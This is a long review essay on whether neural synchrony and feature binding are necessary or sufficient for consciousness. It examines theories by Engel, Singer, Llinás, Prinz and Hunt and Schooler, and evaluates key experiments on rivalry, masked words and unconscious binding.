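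Valerie Hardcastle pointed out that a necessary condition can be uninteresting. The brain needs oxygen and glucose to be conscious, but nobody thinks they explain consciousness. Engel and colleagues answered that in their cats, synchrony had followed what the animals apparently perceived, while firing rates in the same areas had not. They admitted that this was only a correlation and that proving a causal role would require disrupting synchrony alone. They thought this was unlikely to be possible soon in vertebrates, but researchers had come close in insects, using drugs to block synchrony without changing average firing rates. The insects became worse at telling sensory stimuli apart. This is decent evidence that the insect brain uses synchrony, though an animal can discriminate between stimuli without being aware of them.

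The gating theory also requires an account of what signals gain access to. Engel and colleagues thought that conscious behaviour probably results from a large-scale process that includes movement areas, the prefrontal cortex and emotional systems as well as the senses. The gating theory is about how signals get into this process, and it requires a further premise that the signals that get in are conscious.

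Engel and Singer, in *Temporal binding and the neural correlates of sensory awareness* (2001), suggested that synchrony may be involved in arousal, perceptual integration, attentional selection and working memory. Arousal is notable because it concerns the state of consciousness and not only awareness of particular things. Such a broad role makes synchrony a less specific sign of awareness, since an increase in synchrony when people see an image may reflect any of the four processes.

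### The thalamus and a slower rhythm

The gating theory attributes synchrony mostly to the connections between cortical neurons, whereas the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás gave the thalamus a much larger role. *Binding and Consciousness* (Revonsuo and Newman, 1999) describes a version of his theory in which two kinds of loop between thalamus and cortex both oscillate at around 40 Hz. One kind activates the fragments of a sensory experience, such as a colour or a sound, and the other provides a "temporal context" that binds them. In Engel's summary of the theory, both arousal and awareness require this binding.

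So Llinás requires more than neurons for "red" and "square" firing in step. The fragments must also join a context that the second kind of loop supplies. Two cortical areas that synchronised without that loop might satisfy a definition of feature binding, but they wouldn't meet his condition for awareness. Binding in his broader sense is necessary for awareness, but whether it is also sufficient depends on how much one counts as part of the context.

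The theories of Llinás, Singer, and Crick and Koch may be compatible. Revonsuo and Newman note that all three give some role to both connections within the cortex and loops through the thalamus. Singer's group found that stimulating the reticular formation, a brainstem region involved in arousal, strengthened the 40 Hz oscillations that a stimulus produces in the visual cortex. This supports a link between arousal and synchrony. But arousal changes the brain in many other ways, so the result doesn't show that arousal makes an animal conscious by strengthening synchrony.

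James Newman and A. A. Grace accepted that 40 Hz oscillations could plausibly bind an object's features, but thought binding was only a preliminary step. In their theory, a second gate, controlled by structures below the cortex, lets some bound representations into working memory and filters out their competitors. The gate acts on the prefrontal cortex and on the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of object vision. They proposed that this gating produces the stream of consciousness, in which objects and events belong to a continuing episode.

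This second stage would be much slower, perhaps involving synchronous oscillations below 10 Hz. One cycle would then last more than 100 milliseconds, long enough for at least four cycles at 40 Hz, so it could in principle fit several objects one after another. Newman and Grace based the gate on evidence about how subcortical structures control the cortex, but the slow oscillations were a hypothesis.

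Revonsuo and Newman call this second stage binding too, which makes "binding suffices" ambiguous. On Newman and Grace's theory, joining red to square doesn't suffice for consciousness, because the bound object may not pass the second gate. Binding objects into an episode in working memory might suffice, but that kind of binding already includes selection and memory. A theorist could make the sufficiency claim true by adding every other requirement to the meaning of "binding", but then the claim would no longer be about binding in the ordinary sense.

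### Singer's requirement of scale

By 2015 Singer doubted that synchrony as such could mark consciousness, because oscillations and synchrony seemed to him as much a part of ordinary neural processing as changes in firing rate. He proposed that what matters is how widespread, precise and stable the synchrony is.

His account depends on how oscillations control communication between neurons. A neuron in an oscillating group alternates between a phase in which incoming signals easily make it fire and a phase in which inhibition makes it much less responsive. Two groups can communicate if they adjust their frequencies and phases so that signals from one arrive while the other is responsive. Otherwise, most of the signals have little effect. The brain can therefore use fixed anatomical connections to form temporary networks and dissolve them within a fraction of a second.

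Shadlen and Movshon asked how a neuron could pick out the few meaningful coincidences among its inputs. In Singer's account, neurons don't have to read synchrony as a label, because timing affects which signals get through. But the receiving neurons must oscillate strongly enough for this to matter, and researchers disagree about how common such oscillations are.

For Singer, local synchrony makes a signal stand out and helps it spread, whether or not the person becomes aware of anything. If a stimulus remains unconscious, processing should stay within small, fairly isolated networks. Awareness should come with large-scale synchrony in the gamma band or the slower beta band, and Singer thought experiments with briefly flashed words supported this.

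Singer added that the brain must not only pass the information on to systems that control behaviour but also bind widely distributed information into one coherent whole, which he called a meta-representation. He suggested that conscious processing differs from unconscious processing because it can bring previously unrelated contents together in new, higher-order representations. This is much broader than joining a colour to a shape, which a local network could do without making anyone aware of the result. He wrote that conscious experience arises *only if* the brain forms such a whole, which makes it a necessary condition. Certain deep brain systems must also keep the cortex in working order. Destroying them abolishes consciousness, though Singer didn't count them as part of its neural correlate.

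Binding objects by synchrony is in tension with unifying a scene. The neurons for different objects must fire out of step, yet people see a red square and a green circle in a single experience. Singer thought gamma oscillations might be nested within slower theta oscillations that pace the flow of consciousness. If so, the neurons for the two objects could perhaps fire at different points in a shared slower cycle. The synchrony that unifies the scene would then differ from the synchrony that binds the features, and evidence for one wouldn't automatically be evidence for the other.

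Extent, precision and stability also come in degrees. Singer's account therefore needs either a threshold or degrees of consciousness.

### Prinz on attention and working memory

The philosopher Jesse Prinz comes much closer to giving a sufficient condition. In his 2012 book, *The Conscious Brain*, he argues that a representation is conscious when and only when it is integrated in a certain way and attention makes it available to working memory. He holds that the neurons for such a representation fire in gamma synchrony. In an earlier review, *Attention and consciousness*, De Brigard and Prinz wrote that substantial evidence supports attention as both necessary and sufficient for perceptual representations to become conscious.

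Prinz uses "attention" and "integrated" in special senses, which Mole (2013) explains in a review of Prinz's book, *The Conscious Brain*. For Prinz, attention is the process that makes a representation available to working memory. An integrated representation combines several properties of a thing as it appears from a particular viewpoint. Prinz calls such representations "intermediate" because the brain forms them after it detects isolated edges but before it arrives at abstract shapes that are the same from every angle. People seem to experience surfaces and shapes at this middle level. He therefore calls his view the Attended Intermediate Representation theory.

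Feature binding, or something very like it, is part of what makes a representation intermediate. It can't be sufficient for consciousness, because a representation can have its properties integrated and still not be available to working memory. Synchrony comes closer to being sufficient, since if gamma synchrony is how the brain makes an intermediate representation available, such synchrony would always bring awareness in a normal brain. In a passage that appears in Closer to Truth's *Prinz's Neurofunctionalism*, Prinz also writes that neural synchrony is "implicated in the unity of consciousness" and in how long experiences last. In the book's table of contents, he calls the source of that unity "attentional resonance".

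Prinz's theory depends on the premise that availability to working memory makes a representation conscious. Without it, gamma synchrony would just be one way for neurons to communicate. Given the premise, the psychological part of the theory could still be true even if the brain used enhanced firing instead of synchrony, so Roelfsema's evidence against binding by synchrony is a problem more for Prinz's account of the brain mechanism than for his account of when people are conscious.

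The premise has faced two direct challenges. Robert Kentridge, Charles Heywood and Lawrence Weiskrantz studied GY, a man with blindsight, who can respond to some things in a part of his visual field where he reports seeing nothing. GY seemed able to pay attention to objects he wasn't conscious of. One of Prinz's replies was that GY's brain may not form proper intermediate representations of these objects. Mole points out that this reply works only if being intermediate is part of what makes a representation conscious. But elsewhere Prinz seems to say only that intermediate representations happen to be the ones attention acts on. If the reply is right, consciousness requires integration as well as attention. Mole considers the reply a slip and thinks attention alone should explain consciousness.

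In the other challenge, David Soto and colleagues showed people a striped pattern, masked so that they weren't aware of it. The participants then guessed whether a second pattern was tilted relative to the first. They could use the unseen pattern's orientation to do this, so Soto and colleagues concluded that working memory had held it. Prinz answered that a different, more fragile short-term store had held it. This answer is legitimate if something other than awareness distinguishes the two stores. If the only reason to assign a memory to the fragile store is that the person wasn't aware of the pattern, no experiment could count against the theory.

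Mole finds a similar risk of circularity in the definition of working memory. Psychologists often describe it as a store that allows "executive control". If the executive is a conscious subject, the theory amounts only to the claim that people are conscious of what is available to a conscious subject. Defining executive control as any influence that combines with a person's beliefs and desires to affect a choice would include too much. Mole cites a patient with neglect who could see no difference between two drawings of a house, one with flames coming from a window on the left, but consistently preferred the one without flames. The flames affected her choice although she wasn't aware of them. Prinz defines working memory by the brain systems involved, which avoids the circularity if those systems can be identified independently of consciousness.

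Mole also questions whether consciousness requires integration. A 24-year-old man with schizophrenia reported that he saw things flat, in a picture "literally made up of hundreds of pieces", and had to work out what they were. He was plainly conscious of the pieces. If his brain wasn't integrating them into objects, integration of that kind isn't necessary for awareness. But the report doesn't show that he could see without feature binding, because his brain may have correctly joined the colour and shape of each piece.

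### Resonance among things that already have experience

Unlike Prinz's theory, Tam Hunt and Jonathan Schooler's doesn't require attention or working memory. *The Easy Part of the Hard Problem* (Hunt and Schooler, 2019) starts from panpsychism, the view that all matter has at least some rudimentary experience. This raises the "combination problem". If neurons, or even atoms, each have a little experience, how do they combine into a single consciousness such as a person's? Hunt and Schooler answer that they combine through resonance, a term they use interchangeably with synchrony.

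Hunt and Schooler state the theory as a set of axioms and conjectures. The axioms are that all physical things resonate and have some experience, and that neighbouring things come to share a resonance if they are coupled strongly enough. The main conjecture is that a shared resonance combines small conscious entities into a larger one. Signals that arrive in step reinforce each other, so information flows faster and in larger amounts, often with a sudden jump that Hunt and Schooler compare to water freezing. They also conjecture that the larger consciousness contains smaller conscious entities, and that its boundaries depend on the speed and frequency of the resonances that connect its parts.

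In Nautilus' *The Hard Problem of Consciousness Has an Easy Part We Can Solve*, Hunt wrote more plainly that, under certain conditions, things that resonate near each other come to share a resonance, "and thereby a combined consciousness". As he phrases it, these conditions govern whether things come to share a resonance, and once they do, a combined consciousness requires nothing else.

Panpsychism is the premise that allows synchrony to suffice for consciousness. Synchrony can combine the experiences of neurons only if neurons have experiences. If they do, synchrony doesn't have to produce experience from matter that lacks it, which is the hardest thing it has to do on other theories. Hunt and Schooler say that definitive evidence is hard to come by, so they adopt panpsychism as a starting point because it seems more plausible than the alternatives. Someone who rejects panpsychism has little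 reason to accept that synchrony suffices.

Even someone who accepts it can ask why a faster exchange of information would turn many subjects into one, since two people who talk more quickly are still two people. Hunt et al. (2022), in *Where's My Consciousness-Ometer?*, suggest that the brain's electromagnetic fields are probably the primary seat of consciousness. This may offer a better answer, because the fields of neighbouring neurons physically overlap and add together. To support a role for fields, Hunt and Schooler cite Walter Freeman's argument that distant parts of the brain synchronise too quickly for signals between neurons to explain it. That argument is hard to reconcile with the delays between visual areas that Roelfsema cites.

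The theory may also imply that too many things are conscious. Hunt and Schooler's examples of synchrony include fireflies that flash together, the light in a laser, and the Moon, which rotates once per orbit and so keeps the same side facing the Earth. Their main conjecture makes each of these a candidate for a combined consciousness. Hunt and Schooler could use their conjecture about boundaries to exclude some of these cases, or accept that such a consciousness exists and is extremely simple. Stephen Grossberg, whose adaptive resonance theory they cite as a forerunner, avoids the problem by holding that all conscious states are resonant but not all resonant states are conscious.

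On Hunt and Schooler's theory, feature binding is neither necessary nor sufficient. The Moon and the Earth don't represent any features, and a brain that bound features through enhanced firing alone wouldn't thereby combine anything. The theory also treats synchronous binding differently from theories on which phase matters, because Hunt and Schooler mainly use "shared resonance" to mean oscillation at the same frequency. Neurons for a red square and neurons for a green circle could all oscillate at 40 Hz, with the two groups half a cycle apart, and still share a resonance. That could help explain why both objects appear in one experience. But the frequency would be the same if the square were green and the circle red, so it can't determine which colour the person sees on which shape.

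## In awake observers, does synchrony follow awareness or only binding?

Three experiments with awake people or animals became the standard evidence that synchrony goes with awareness. One used conflicting patterns shown to a cat's two eyes, one used faces hidden in black-and-white patches, and one used words flashed between masks. All three found more synchrony for stimuli that were perceived. But they are open to Ian Gold's objection that whatever a subject sees is already bound, so the synchrony might reflect only the binding.

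### Cats with conflicting images

When each eye sees a different image and the brain can't fuse them, perception switches between the two, although the images stay the same. This is called binocular rivalry, and it lets experimenters study how neurons respond to an image with and without awareness of it.

In *Synchronization of oscillatory responses in visual cortex correlates with perception* (1997), Fries, Roelfsema and colleagues used rivalry with awake cats that had had a squint since early in life. They showed the two eyes stripes drifting in different directions and recorded through wires in the first two visual areas. Cats can't report what they see, so the experimenters relied on a reflex that makes the eyes follow a drifting pattern. They took whichever pattern the eyes followed to be the one the cat perceived.

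When only one eye viewed a pattern, the neurons driven by the two eyes didn't differ in firing rate or synchrony. During rivalry, the neurons for the winning pattern became more synchronous and those for the losing pattern became less synchronous, while their firing rates still didn't differ. Earlier recordings from monkeys fit this. In the early visual areas, fewer than half of the neurons changed their firing when perception switched, and when a neuron's preferred image disappeared from perception, its firing was about as likely to rise as to fall. Firing rates clearly followed perception only in the inferotemporal cortex. Engel suggested that the changes there might result from changes in synchrony at earlier stages.

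The eye-movement measure is reasonable, since in people the direction the eyes follow matches the direction they see almost perfectly. But timing may affect the eyes without involving awareness, so a cat's eyes could in principle follow the more synchronous signal whether or not the cat is aware of it. In another cat experiment that Engel describes, researchers stimulated two sites in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that directs the eyes. Simultaneous pulses produced the average of the two eye movements that the sites produced separately. Pulses 5 or 10 milliseconds apart moved the eyes in the same direction but about twice as far. This result is only a reason for caution, because those movements were quick jumps, not the slower following movements in the rivalry experiment.

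### Gold's objection

The cat presumably saw the winning pattern as one set of stripes moving together. Perhaps synchrony rose because the brain was binding those stripes, and something else made the cat aware of them.

Engel and colleagues argued that the brain can bind without awareness. They cited patients with blindsight or neglect who respond faster to one thing because of a related thing they didn't see, or who fill in a pattern they are only partly aware of. They also thought Gold had missed their main point. They expected binding and consciousness to be closely linked because, on their theory, synchrony selects whatever it binds.

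That explains why the theory predicts the result, but Gold asked whether the result supports the theory over a rival on which synchrony only binds. The answer depends on whether the cat's brain had also bound the losing pattern. Engel and colleagues said that binding occurred only for the pattern the animal tracked, but their evidence was that only the neurons responding to that pattern were synchronous. If synchrony is the test for binding, the losing pattern is unbound by definition, and no experiment of this kind could separate the two theories.

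### A design that would separate them

A better experiment would vary binding and awareness independently, and would measure binding by its effects on behaviour. With the red square and the green circle, there would be four cases:

| | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| **Bound** | People see both objects and report which colour went with which shape. | People see nothing, but the pairing of colours and shapes affects their later responses. |
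| **Unbound** | People see the colours and shapes but can only guess the pairing. | The colours and shapes affect later responses, but the pairing makes no difference. |

If synchrony follows binding, it should be strong whenever features are bound, even if the object is unseen (the top row). If it follows awareness, it should be strong whenever the object is seen, even if its features are not bound (the left column). The gating theory predicts some synchrony whenever features are bound, and the most when the object is also seen.

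On Gold's view, which Engel and colleagues shared on this point, the lower left cell is empty, but there are candidates for it. *Binding and the Phenomenal Unity of Consciousness* (Revonsuo, 1999) describes people with apperceptive agnosia, who have simple visual sensations but don't seem to see solid forms or surfaces. They may work out what an object is from its colour or texture, and observers can mistake them for blind. It is unclear how much binding remains in these people, as it is for the schizophrenic man who saw the world in pieces.

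But the experiment doesn't need that cell. Comparing the two cells in the top row holds binding fixed and varies awareness, and comparing the two on the right holds awareness fixed and varies binding. Gold's objection is therefore good against particular experiments, but it doesn't show that the question is unanswerable. The experiment does depend on finding things that people's brains bind but that they don't see.

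The winning pattern in the cat experiment belongs in the upper left cell. The losing pattern belongs in the right column, but nobody measured whether the brain had bound it, so it could go in either row.

### Hidden faces

The blog post *Synchrony and "Perception's Shadow"* (2006) summarises an experiment that Eugenio Rodriguez and colleagues published in 1999. They showed ten people stark black-and-white pictures that look like faces when upright and like meaningless patches when upside down. Around the time people perceived a face, gamma-band activity at distant scalp electrodes became synchronous. The synchrony then broke down, and it returned around the time they responded.

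People saw a picture in both conditions, which differed mainly in whether people grouped its patches into a face. The experiment therefore compares the upper left cell with something close to the lower left one. Because it varies binding while holding fixed whether people were aware of a picture, it is better evidence that synchrony follows binding than that it follows awareness. One could fairly object that people were aware of a face in only one condition, but that was also the condition in which they had bound the parts of a face, so the two changes occurred together, as Gold feared.

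The difference may also be an artefact. An electrode records voltage relative to a reference point, and *EEG phase synchrony differences across visual perception conditions* (2005) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment in which the result depended on the location of that point and the frequencies analysed. The difference appeared when the reference was on the nose, where it picked up contaminating signals. With better choices the difference vanished, and people showed synchrony whether or not they saw a face. If that is right, the face experiment provides little evidence about either binding or awareness.

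### Seen and unseen words

Melloni, Molina and colleagues, in *Synchronization of Neural Activity across Cortical Areas Correlates with Conscious Perception*, came closer to comparing the two cells in the top row. In their 2007 experiment, 15 people saw a Spanish word for 33 milliseconds, with patterned masks before and after it. About half a second later, they saw a second word that was easy to see, and judged whether the two words were the same. The experimenters made the first word visible or invisible by changing the masks' brightness. People were right 94.5% of the time when the word was visible and 52.2% when it wasn't, which is no better than guessing.

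The researchers recorded from 64 electrodes, which make 2,016 pairs. For each pair they calculated a phase-locking value:

PLV = |(1/N) Σ exp(i(φ_n − ψ_n))|

N is the number of trials, and φ_n and ψ_n are the phases at the two electrodes on trial n. The formula works like the order parameter R, but each arrow stands for the difference in phase on one trial, and the average is over trials. If one electrode is a quarter-cycle behind the other on every trial, PLV is 1, although R for the pair would be only 0.71 each time. If the difference varies at random, PLV is near 0. Each person did 320 trials, 80 in each of four conditions, and with 80 trials chance alone gives a PLV of about 0.1.

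Seen and unseen words produced about the same amount of gamma activity at individual electrodes. But between 80 and 130 milliseconds after the word appeared, phase-locking between electrodes at 50 to 57 Hz was higher for seen words. Many pairs of electrodes over the back, sides and front of the head were phase-locked when people saw the word, compared with only a few when they didn't.

A separate test on 20 other people showed that the brain still processed the unseen words. Participants saw a visible word after an invisible one and classified the visible word as natural or manmade. They were about 15 milliseconds faster when both words belonged to the same category, as with "key" before "house", than when they didn't, as with "key" before "dog". To get the invisible word's meaning from print, the brain presumably had to combine strokes into letters and letters into a word. So the unseen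 words probably belong in the upper right cell, and the difference in long-range synchrony between seen and unseen words is evidence that this synchrony follows something more than binding.

Reading a familiar word involves overlearned binding, so the experiment doesn't test ad hoc binding. The small priming effect also doesn't show that the brain bound unseen words as often or as completely as seen ones. Melloni and colleagues thought the unseen words were processed thoroughly, partly because gamma activity at individual electrodes was so similar for seen and unseen words, but similar activity needn't mean equal binding.

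The statistics also leave some room for doubt. The difference in synchrony was only just significant (p = 0.044). The researchers chose which time and frequency windows to test by searching a wide range of the same data for differences between the conditions, which tends to make a difference look more significant than it is. Each estimate used 128 milliseconds of signal, so the synchrony may not have begun exactly when it seemed to.

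Scalp electrodes can also make distant brain areas look synchronous when the signal from a single source reaches many of them at once. According to *Distinct MEG correlates of conscious experience, perceptual reversals and stabilization*, this may have happened in some rivalry studies, where a few sources at the back of the brain could account for apparently widespread synchrony. Melloni and colleagues had decent evidence against this explanation for their own data. The signal from a single source would reach all the electrodes without delay, but the phase differences they found weren't centred on zero. Synchrony should also weaken with distance if one source's signal is spreading across the scalp, and they found that it didn't.

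Melloni and colleagues were less successful in ruling out a shared response to the stimulus. If a visible word resets the oscillations in two areas at the same moment on every trial, their phase difference will be stable even if the areas never communicate. They found that the average electrical response to the word was the same in both conditions during this interval. But they had filtered out everything above 20 cycles a second before averaging, so a response at 50 to 57 cycles wouldn't have shown up.

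Even with these problems, the experiment is probably the best of the three. Recordings from inside the brains of ten patients, which suffer much less from spreading signals, gave a similar result. Unseen words produced gamma activity in many cortical areas within about 300 milliseconds, but no coherent activity over long distances.

These recordings are also evidence against local gamma activity as a mark of awareness, since it occurred without awareness. Awareness can also change while local gamma activity stays the same. In another experiment, people reported seeing an image more often if it was clearer or if they had seen it before. Gamma activity in their higher visual areas increased with clarity, but earlier exposure did not affect it. A synchrony theorist who wants a correlate of awareness therefore has better reason to choose long-range synchrony, as Singer proposed.

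### Forming a percept and keeping it

If synchrony is part of what makes people aware of things, it should presumably last as long as the awareness does. Someone can look at a red square for ten seconds and be aware of it throughout, but the synchrony in Melloni and colleagues' experiment lasted around 100 milliseconds.

Revonsuo and three colleagues had tested this more directly in 1997, with eight people and a random-dot stereogram, a picture that looks like scattered dots until the viewer's eyes fuse it correctly and a three-dimensional shape appears. In one part of the experiment, people looked steadily at the picture, and gamma activity (power from 36 to 44 cycles a second) didn't differ significantly between seeing the dots and seeing the shape. In another part, people started with the dots and pressed a button when they saw the shape clearly. Gamma activity rose between 500 and 300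 milliseconds before the press, compared with trials on a picture that contained no shape.

Seeing dots and seeing a solid shape are very different experiences. As Revonsuo points out, something in the brain has to differ between them for as long as they last, and gamma power apparently doesn't. He concluded that 40 Hz synchronisation helps to construct a percept but isn't the correlate of what a person sees. His result is equally a problem for the view that synchrony maintains binding, because the dots stayed grouped into a shape without any extra gamma activity. It suggests that synchrony accompanies the process of binding and stops once the brain has a stable result.

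Engel and colleagues welcomed the first half of this, since their theory gives synchrony a role in selecting what enters awareness. They replied to the other half that the viewers were probably well practised and knew what shape to expect, so the brain had little to work out, and that nothing in the task depended on what the viewers saw. They also pointed out that Revonsuo's group had measured the strength of gamma activity at each electrode, while synchrony between electrodes can change a lot without any large change in strength. This last reply is the strongest, and Melloni and colleagues later found exactly that pattern, though only for a moment.

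Other experiments also tie gamma activity to the moment perception changes. *To Perceive or Not Perceive* reports that gamma activity rose when people discovered an object hidden in black-and-white patches, no matter when the discovery came. In *Rhythms of Consciousness*, Doesburg, Green and colleagues (2009) asked nine people to press buttons whenever their perception switched during rivalry. They found two bursts of gamma activity, about 570 and 250 milliseconds before each press, involving frontal and parietal areas. They interpreted this to mean that the brain assembles a new synchronous network several times a second, and that each one is a separate moment of experience.

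The timing of the bursts doesn't quite support this. Doesburg and colleagues estimated, from how long people take to press a button, that the new percept appeared at about the time of the later burst. If so, the earlier burst came about a third of a second before the switch, when people were presumably still seeing the old image. It might have renewed the old percept, as the theory suggests, or helped to build the new one. In either case, a burst of gamma activity doesn't by itself indicate that anything new has entered awareness.

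A much larger study, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Cogitate Consortium, 2025), bears on how long synchrony lasts. The consortium used three methods to record brain activity from 256 people while they looked at clearly visible images for half a second to a second and a half. Supporters of both theories had agreed on the predictions beforehand. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a certain kind of causal integration within a system, and it predicts that areas at the back of the cortex will stay synchronised for as long as people see the image. The consortium didn't find this sustained synchronisation. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people are conscious of information that the brain makes widely available, with a large role for frontal areas. The consortium did find synchronisation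 between frontal and early visual areas that varied with what people were looking at.

Everyone could see the images, so all the trials belong in the left-hand column, and the study can't show whether synchrony distinguishes seen things from unseen ones. But like Revonsuo's experiment, it suggests that people can go on seeing something without continuous synchrony, although failing to detect synchrony doesn't prove there was none. A theorist could also say that a brief episode of synchrony is enough to bring something into awareness, and that another process keeps it there. This is coherent, but the other process would then be a better candidate for the correlate of awareness than synchrony is.

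### Attention and report

The experiments also differ in what subjects were doing besides seeing. Hardcastle objected that the cat experiment controlled for neither attention nor working memory, although Engel and his colleagues considered both necessary for awareness. They admitted that these controls were missing, but cited as support other studies in which synchrony rose when animals attended to something or held it in memory. Those studies make the problem worse, because if attention increases synchrony, a cat that was attending to the winning pattern would have shown the same result even if synchrony had nothing to do with awareness.

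In Melloni and colleagues' experiment, people who had seen the first word could get ready to compare it with the second. When they had seen the first word, synchrony was higher just 10 to 40 milliseconds after the second appeared, too early to be much of a response to it. The researchers interpreted this as anticipation. Long-range gamma synchrony therefore appeared both when people saw a word and when they were expecting one.

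It may be possible to separate attention from conscious perception by frequency. Gallotto and colleagues mention a proposal that attention goes with higher gamma frequencies and conscious perception with middle ones. Melloni and colleagues' results happen to fit this proposal. Seen and unseen words differed at 50 to 57 cycles a second, while the difference that looked like anticipation was at 67 to 80. One experiment is weak evidence, though, especially when the researchers chose the frequencies after looking at the data.

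Reporting a percept also takes brain activity. The people in Doesburg and colleagues' experiment pressed the buttons with their right hands, and the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, took part in only the later of the two bursts, so some of that burst was probably preparation for the press. Revonsuo raises a similar worry about an experiment in which both real triangles and illusory ones (where the viewer sees edges that aren't there) produced a 40 Hz response about 300 milliseconds after they appeared. People were watching for a target that looked much like a real triangle, so the response may have come from checking for the target. That possibility weakens the experiment as evidence that gamma activity reflects what people see and not just what is in front of them.

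The cat experiment has an advantage here, because a reflex doesn't require the animal to decide or report anything. Researchers have since begun to use eye reflexes to track rivalry in people too.

### Cause or index

Hardcastle also argued that the cat experiment shows at most that synchrony "indexes" consciousness. Even if synchrony isn't just a distant cause like the oxygen supply, it might only be a sign of some other mechanism that produces awareness, as smoke is a sign of fire. Melloni and colleagues similarly leave open whether the early synchrony they found is already the correlate of awareness or whether awareness comes only with the later processes it seems to trigger.

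Besides the insect experiments, Engel and colleagues cited a comparison of the two eyes in cats with a squint. These cats often develop amblyopia in the weaker eye, so that vision is blurred and distorted and nearby contours interfere with one another. Neurons driven by that eye fired as much as those driven by the normal eye, but less synchronously. This is still a correlation, but it seems to favour binding over awareness, because people with amblyopia can generally see things with the weaker eye but have trouble separating and combining the parts of what they see.

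Engel and colleagues concluded that their data show at least that synchrony indexes awareness. The evidence doesn't support that claim for synchrony in general. A good index would be present whenever people are aware of something, but Revonsuo's viewers kept seeing the shape without extra gamma activity. It would also be absent otherwise, or at least not appear for many other reasons. The commentary *Is gamma band synchrony sufficient and necessary for consciousness?* lists studies that found increased gamma synchronisation during perceptual learning, voluntary movement, mental rotation and looking at unpleasant pictures. A more defensible claim is that a brief rise in long-range synchrony often occurs when something enters awareness. So far, the evidence that this rise isn't just more binding comes mainly from studies of words, where the binding is overlearned.

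## Can features be bound without awareness?

The unseen words in Melloni and colleagues' experiment were familiar, so the experiment shows at most that the brain can use overlearned binding without awareness. It is harder to find out whether the brain can bind a new combination of features, such as a red square, when the person is unaware of it.

Psychologists usually ask whether consciousness is necessary for binding. This is logically the same as asking whether binding suffices for consciousness, because if binding never occurs without consciousness, then consciousness is present wherever binding is. One good case of unconscious binding would refute the claim that binding suffices, and repeated failures to find such a case give the claim some support. Even then, binding might only be a reliable sign of awareness, because awareness might make binding possible.

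### The cost of a partial repetition

People can't report which features they combined in an object they didn't see, so experimenters need an indirect measure. Colzato (2005), in *Commonalities of feature integration processing in and across perception and action planning*, describes one that Bernhard Hommel developed. Participants see two objects in turn and respond to the second, which may repeat both features of the first, only one of them, or neither.

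Suppose the features are orientation and location, and the brain stores them separately. A response takes T milliseconds when neither feature repeats. A repeated orientation saves a milliseconds and a repeated location saves b. The four response times are then:

- neither repeats: T
- only orientation repeats: T − a
- only location repeats: T − b
- both repeat: T − a − b

The partial-repetition cost is the average time for the two partial repetitions minus the average for the other two cases. If the savings add up, the times in each pair sum to 2T − a − b, so the difference is zero however large the savings are.

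If the brain has linked two features, repeating only one of them brings back the other, which is now wrong. For example, when a vertical patch on the left is followed by a vertical patch on the right, the second patch brings back "left", and the person needs extra time to overcome it. There is no conflict when both features repeat, because the feature brought back is correct, or when both change, because nothing is brought back. Hommel found this pattern with visible objects. People did about as well after a complete change as after a complete repetition, and worse after a partial repetition. If responses took 515 milliseconds after partial repetitions and 500 in the other two cases, the slowdown would be 15 milliseconds.

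According to *What is behind partial repetition costs?* (2023), it is still unclear why partial-repetition costs arise, and a signalling mechanism may contribute to them as well as binding. Schöpper, Lappe and Frings (2022) note that researchers have also questioned whether such effects occur in all kinds of action. Still, a partial-repetition cost is better evidence of binding than ordinary priming is, because it depends on the combination of features and not just on each feature separately.

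### A striped patch that people did not see

Keizer, Hommel and Lamme (2015), in *Consciousness is not necessary for visual feature binding*, used this method with a Gabor patch, a small patch of stripes with blurred edges. They masked the patch to vary whether people were aware of it, and tested whether the brain spontaneously bound the patch's orientation to its location. Their results suggested that it did, even when people were unaware of the patch. They concluded that consciousness isn't necessary for binding, and that the two have a "less intimate relationship" than researchers had supposed.

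This is the most direct evidence against the claim that binding suffices for consciousness, but it involves only one object, unlike the case of the red square and the green circle. As Colzato points out, a single object poses no binding problem. If only one orientation and one location are active, the brain will pair them correctly just by linking whatever is active at the same time. In her experiments with visible objects, the "mere co-occurrence" of features was enough to link them. With two objects in view, linking everything active would produce the confusion that binding is supposed to prevent.

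### Unseen colours and shapes

Colour and shape would make a better test than orientation and location. In *Unconscious Processing of Unattended Features in Human Visual Cortex*, Emmanouil, Burton and Ro (2013) showed people a small blue or green square or diamond for about 17 milliseconds. A larger coloured shape followed immediately and was both the mask and the target. Participants had to report the target's shape and ignore its colour. They were fastest when the masked figure matched the target in both shape and colour, and a match in only one didn't seem to help.

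That result suggests binding but doesn't establish it. The researchers found a significant difference between the fully matching trials and the average of the other three conditions (p = 0.017). Separate features could have produced the same difference. Suppose a matching shape saves 10 milliseconds and a matching colour saves another 10. A full match then saves 20, while the other conditions save 10, 10 and 0, an average of about 7. To show binding, a full match would have to save more than the sum of what each feature saves alone. The test for this wasn't significant (p = 0.19), although with only seven people in the analysis it could have missed a real effect.

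Brain scans of the same people were inconclusive. Activity fell after full matches in several visual areas, including the primary visual cortex, but in these areas the effect of a full match wasn't significantly greater than the sum of the separate effects. It was significantly greater in one region of the left parietal lobe (p = 0.008), but the researchers had picked that region because full matches differed there from the other three conditions, and choosing a region this way makes such a result more likely.

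Emmanouil and colleagues thought binding was the simplest explanation but acknowledged others. For instance, priming might have an effect only above some threshold, and it might reach that threshold only when both features matched. They said a clear answer would require displays with several unseen objects, so that researchers could compare different pairings of the same features.

The bachelor's thesis *Unconscious binding of visual object-features?* tested whether the brain binds colour and shape without awareness. It used continuous flash suppression, in which rapidly changing patterns shown to one eye hide an image shown to the other. Visible objects affected people's responses to the next object, but hidden ones did not. If the hidden colours and shapes had no measurable effect even separately, the experiment couldn't show whether the brain had bound them.

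### Is unconscious binding fragile?

Lin and He proposed in *Seeing the invisible* that the brain binds the features of things a person can't see, but that this binding is more fragile than conscious binding. They called this the "unconscious binding hypothesis" and based it mainly on experiments with binocular rivalry and similar methods. Long exposure to an unseen pattern, or to unseen motion in one direction, changed how people saw later patterns and motion, but unseen spiral motion had no such effect. To detect a spiral, the brain has to combine different directions of motion at different places, so perhaps that combining failed.

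Experiments with faces also suggest that the brain binds some basic features without awareness but doesn't go on to assign an identity to the result. *Non-Conscious Processing of Motion Coherence Can Boost Conscious Access* (2013) describes how, after people are exposed to a distorted face, a normal face looks distorted in the opposite way, even if the first face was hidden from awareness. But a hidden face doesn't seem to change who a later face looks like.

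The hypothesis that unconscious binding is fragile is testable only if it specifies in advance when the binding will fail. Otherwise it could fit any result, because researchers could attribute any failure to find unconscious binding to its fragility.

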